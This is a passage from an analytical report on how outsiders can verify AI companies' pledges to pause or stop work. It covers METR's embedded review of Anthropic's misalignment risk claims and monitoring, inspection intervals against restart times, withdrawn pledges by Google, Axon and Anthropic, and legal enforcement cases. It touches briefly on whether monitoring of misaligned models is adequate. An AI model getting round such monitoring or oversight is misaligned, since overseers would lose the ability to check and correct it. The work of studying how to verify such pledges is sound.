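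In October METR reviewed Anthropic's later claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

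METR might therefore be unlikely to detect a problem, so its agreement with Anthropic is only modest reassurance. Access did change METR's view on one point. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's staff then assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say where those conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

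The case also shows how an insider can test a company's public wording. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a confidential version of that report was less definite, and that in it Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not exactly false, but "about two" would probably have given readers a different impression. An evaluator could compare the announcement of a pause with internal plans in the same way.

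Evaluators should find it easier to verify a training pause than to judge the risk of catastrophe. Whether a training job ran on a given date is a matter of fact, whereas METR found that much of the redacted evidence on research speed had several plausible interpretations. But evaluators may still find it hard to know whether the company has supplied all the job records.

### Arguments for embedding and doubts about it

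The best argument for embedded evaluators is that companies otherwise control the evidence. Anthropic's reports on its models are hundreds of pages long, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a report's length doesn't show how complete it is.

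Testing finished models can't fill the gap. Outsiders have often received a model only shortly before its release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests can't verify a pause either, because a finished model carries no reliable record of whether its developer stopped training it for two weeks in August.

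Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

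Personal ties probably matter less when an evaluator is reading job records than when judging whether a model is safe, but they could still make the evaluator slower to ask why a cluster is missing from the list. The shortage of staff is a more practical problem. Six people can check one well-defined pause, but they would struggle to assess a leading AI company's models, monitoring and security at the same time.

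The point about authority weakens Amodei's comparison with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If Anthropic withdrew the invitation, outsiders would notice and might find the timing suspicious, but the evaluators would no longer be there to find out what had happened. Amodei partly answers this objection in his November essay, where he proposes that legislation should cover embedded evaluators.

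Money can also affect independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz still thought its role looked much like contract work, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. That may make Goodfire more useful to OpenAI without giving the public much reason to rely on its verdict.

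Even independent evaluators need more than access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. If a company announced a pause in advance and said which training runs it covered, evaluators could observe the pause instead of reconstructing it later.

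### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Donald Trump. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December. The White House announced this deadline on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

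Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Internal controls are the checks a company applies to itself, such as requiring a senior manager to approve every large training run. Auditors could use this control to verify a pause by comparing the approvals with the scheduler's records and the bills for rented chips. If they only confirmed that the company had an approval procedure, they would learn little about whether anyone had started a run without approval.

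Anthropic's delay is awkward to check because the company plans to start pretraining in January, possibly before the standards exist. An auditor who arrived on 31 December would have to work out from old records how the chips had been used since November, unless METR's staff had been keeping track.

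## How long a stop lasts and what enforces it

Anthropic has said when its delay should end, but most discontinuation claims have no end date. A company can truthfully say that it has stopped developing a capability and start again the next day, so a verifier who has confirmed a stop has to decide how soon to check again.

### How often to check

That depends on the restart time, R. Let T be the longest gap between checks, and L the time the verifier needs to detect a violation and respond to it once a check begins. The verifier can step in before the company regains the capability only if

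T + L < R

Suppose a company would need 26 weeks to rebuild a model it has deleted. A verifier checks every 13 weeks, takes four weeks to analyse the results, and needs another six weeks to get a court order. In the worst case, the company resumes work the day after a check. The verifier then discovers this after 17 weeks and gets its order after 23, three weeks before the model is ready.

Under this schedule, only one check comes in time to catch a violation. If each check has a 70% chance of detecting one, the company has a 30% chance of avoiding detection until it is too late. With checks every four weeks, three would come in time, and if they were independent, together they would catch about 97% of violations. The true figure would probably be lower, because a project that has only just restarted leaves few traces.

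If the company kept the weights and could have the model running again in three days, quarterly checks would let it use the model for almost three months before anyone looked. Even daily checks would leave less than two days to analyse the results and act. The verifier would need continuous monitoring or a way to make a restart slower. For example, the company could encrypt its last copy of the weights and split the key with the verifier, so that neither could decrypt the file alone. This works only if no other copy exists.

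Even nuclear inspectors don't always aim to detect a violation before it can be completed. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of unused plutonium within a month, but it estimates that plutonium metal can be made into weapon components in seven to ten days. A late check can still deter a company from restarting if getting caught has serious consequences, but it can't stop one that restarts anyway.

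A company that stopped because a rival promised to stop would respond to a violation by restarting, which also takes time. If restarting took 22 weeks, quarterly checks and four weeks of analysis would bring the total delay to 39 weeks. The company would regain the capability 13 weeks after the rival did.

### What makes a restart faster or slower

| What the company keeps | How it shortens a restart | What would lengthen it |
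|---|---|---|
| Weights | No new training run | Deletion in front of a verifier, or a split key |
| Data | No need to collect and label examples again | Deletion of the collection and its copies |
| Code and experiment records | Engineers don't repeat failed attempts | Deletion, though engineers remember the main ideas |
| Staff | No hiring | Moving specialists to unrelated work |
| Suppliers | Chips and contractors are available at once | Ending the contracts |

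The restart time can also shrink as chips and training methods improve, even if the company does nothing. If progress elsewhere cut the restart time from 26 weeks to 13 within a year, the verifier's 23-week worst case would be ten weeks too slow. The verifier should therefore re-estimate the restart time regularly, not just when the company makes its pledge.

### When another firm takes over the work

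A company can keep its promise while other companies continue the work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department used AI to analyse drone footage. The department kept the capability by continuing the project with other contractors, including Palantir.

A successor is more suspicious if it got its technology or staff from the company that renounced the work. That company might sell the code and weights, license its patents, or move the whole team into a new firm. A verifier can look for these transfers in asset sales and licences, and should ask whether the company kept shares in the new firm or a right to buy the technology back. If it did, it may be able to regain the capability by signing a contract. A pledge can forbid the company to sell or license the technology unless the buyer accepts the same restrictions. Even then, if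 the company goes bankrupt, its administrators may want to sell the technology to pay creditors.

No company can recall weights once it has published them. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA language models, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but it could not remove the copies on people's own computers. A company that renounces a capability after publishing a model that has it can promise only to stop distributing and improving the model.

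### Pledges that companies withdrew openly

Google adopted a set of AI principles in 2018 in response to an outcry over its work on Maven, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", as quoted by Fortune (2025). Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, a blog post published that day, the company pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. It also argued that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

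Human rights groups objected that Google could drop its promises whenever it liked. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law, according to the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*. Amnesty International called on Google to recommit and on governments to regulate. Human Rights Watch (2025) noted that it was unclear how far Google had followed the old principles, but that Google's workers had been able to cite them when objecting to a project. The pledge therefore had some value inside the company, even though outsiders could not verify it.

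Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, held back from face recognition in 2019 on the advice of its AI ethics board. In December 2025 it began testing the technology with police in Edmonton, Canada. The cameras checked faces against a "high risk" watch list of about 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Axon's chief executive, Smith (2025), wrote that the technology had become much more accurate, oversight rules were clearer, and police wanted it. Smith called the trial early field research, not a product launch.

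Smith also wrote that "we never stopped working", and Axon had in fact continued its laboratory research throughout the pause. The 2019 pledge allowed this, because Axon had declined to sell face matching on its cameras but had said it would keep studying the technology. The research also meant that Axon could restart quickly. A city council would have been wrong to infer from the moratorium that Axon was years away from such a product.

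Barry Friedman, a former chair of Axon's ethics board, feared that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or testing. He and most of the board had resigned in 2022 over a plan for drones armed with Tasers, so the people who had persuaded Axon to pause were no longer there to oversee the work when it resumed. Biometric Update reported that Gideon Christian, a law professor, objected to using cameras meant for monitoring the police to monitor the public. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the Edmonton police had not obtained approval for the trial.

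Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities and listed the safeguards a model would need if it crossed them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026 and replaced it with public goals that it would grade itself on.

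Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for revising its policy. The company had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the stricter safeguards alone, such as protecting weights against the most capable state hackers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic argues in the revised policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

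Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason that matters more for verification. He said the policy had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A company that must stop when its model reaches a certain score on a test has a motive to doubt the test.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Karnofsky but concludes instead that companies should not write the rules and then judge their own compliance. Gallagher notes that two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Nine months after it dropped the commitment, Anthropic did delay pretraining, so a company may still pause without a standing promise, but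 other developers could not have counted on it to do so.

### What can make a pledge binding

A company is usually free to withdraw a voluntary pledge. It has much less freedom to break the pledge while telling people that it is keeping it:

| What makes the claim binding | Who checks | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deception law | A consumer regulator, often after a complaint or press report | In the US, usually an order first, then over $50,000 per violation of that order |
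| Law on statements to investors | The securities regulator, or shareholders who sue | Fines and damages |
| A contract | The other party, if it has a right to audit | Damages, or the loss of the contract |
| A court's or regulator's order | The party that won the order, or the regulator | Fines for contempt, or new penalties |

Investor law covers only statements that would matter to investors, which may exclude statements about a small research project. When the law does apply, a company can face a large penalty. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle charges that it had described misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it knew the misuse had already happened.

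A contract can set precise terms for a stop. A customer could require a supplier to stop a particular activity, admit an auditor twice a year and pay a fixed sum for each breach. But the customer could agree to drop these terms, and members of the public generally can't enforce a contract between other people.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Gallagher notes that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and that Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to satisfy the law. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in its voluntary policy, where it could change them without legal consequences.

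### The assessor who missed Cambridge Analytica

An order can also require regular outside checks for many years. In 2012 Facebook settled an earlier privacy case with the FTC and agreed to an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, but the FTC had to approve the choice.

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively. During that period, Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. Journalists revealed the scale of the problem to the public in March 2018.

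An assessor can make this mistake without lying or being careless. PricewaterhouseCoopers was checking whether Facebook had suitable controls and operated them as it said, not looking for data that had already left the company. It also relied partly on Facebook's own account of those controls.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had broken the 2012 order. Under the new terms, the assessor has to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers say. Facebook also has to report incidents affecting 500 or more users to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering them. The FTC therefore no longer has to wait up to two years for an assessment to learn of an incident that Facebook reports, but the assessor still has to find any that Facebook hides.

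### The order against NSO

In May 2019 the Israeli company NSO Group exploited a flaw in WhatsApp to install its Pegasus spyware on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp sued, and in October 2025 Phyllis Hamilton, a federal judge in California, permanently banned NSO from the platform. NSO may not develop, sell or use technology that interacts with WhatsApp, either directly or through a third party. It must also destroy its existing code for such technology, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026).

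Hamilton explained the ban in *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). WhatsApp had argued that without an injunction NSO would be "like a safecracker who still has all his tools". Each time WhatsApp blocked one method of attack, NSO developed another. Hamilton found that NSO still had the expertise and commercial motive to return and hide its access.

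NSO objected that destroying its code would be irreversible, according to CyberScoop. Destruction would slow a restart, but NSO's engineers had already rebuilt their methods more than once. Hamilton declined to suspend the ban while NSO appealed, according to The Record's *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp*.

The order's provisions for checking compliance are weak. WhatsApp had asked that NSO certify its compliance, but Hamilton removed the requirement, partly because she had not imposed it in other cases. She also excluded NSO's foreign government customers from the order because they were not parties to the case. The order does not require anyone to inspect NSO's computers, so WhatsApp has to rely mainly on detecting violations from its own systems. It might notice an attack but would have little chance of noticing that NSO had kept the code. US investors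 took over NSO around the time of the ruling, according to CTech's *Endgame for Pegasus?*, but a change of shareholders does not release a company from a court order.

In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. A Meta investigator linked 23 new accounts to NSO through technical signs and patterns of behaviour but withheld the details because they could help spyware makers avoid detection. Hamilton refused the request on 16 October, writing that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

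As Rijo emphasises, Hamilton did not find that NSO had complied. Contempt requires "clear and convincing" evidence, so WhatsApp could reasonably believe that NSO was behind the accounts, and block them, without being able to prove it in court. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would give the spyware industry complete impunity. But a court that punished NSO on undisclosed evidence might punish an innocent company. A possible compromise is to let outside lawyers and a neutral expert examine the detection methods under a confidentiality order that keeps the methods secret from NSO's engineers.

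### Whether an open reversal is better than a secret one

When a company announces that it is reversing a pledge, customers can leave, legislators can respond, and rivals can reconsider their own pledges. Anthropic also publishes earlier versions of its policy, with marked-up comparisons for many of the revisions, so readers can see what it changed. If a company kept its pledge on its website but ignored it, outsiders would have to detect the reversal themselves before they could respond.

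The critics can reply that a pledge is worth little if a company can drop it at any time, because it describes only what the company intends today. If a company has a 20% chance of withdrawing its pledge each year, the pledge has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting five years. Google and Axon each kept theirs for about six and a half years, and Anthropic kept its commitment for less than two and a half. Google and Anthropic also published their changes as they took effect, so nobody outside the companies had time to prepare.

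Making withdrawal more expensive would strengthen a pledge, but it could also encourage secrecy. Let C be what an open reversal costs the company, F what it would lose if someone caught it breaking the pledge in secret, and D the detection probability. A company that has decided to resume has a financial reason to be open about it only if

D × F > C

If an open reversal costs $10 million and D is 20%, F has to exceed $50 million. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is far too small by itself, although the company might also lose customers. A penalty as large as Facebook's $5 billion would be enough even if D were only 1%.

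Requiring notice may be a better way to strengthen a pledge. A company could promise to announce any reversal 90 days before resuming work and accept a much larger penalty for resuming in secret. This would give rivals and regulators time to react. The notice period would not slow a company willing to cheat, so the verifier would have to keep checking.
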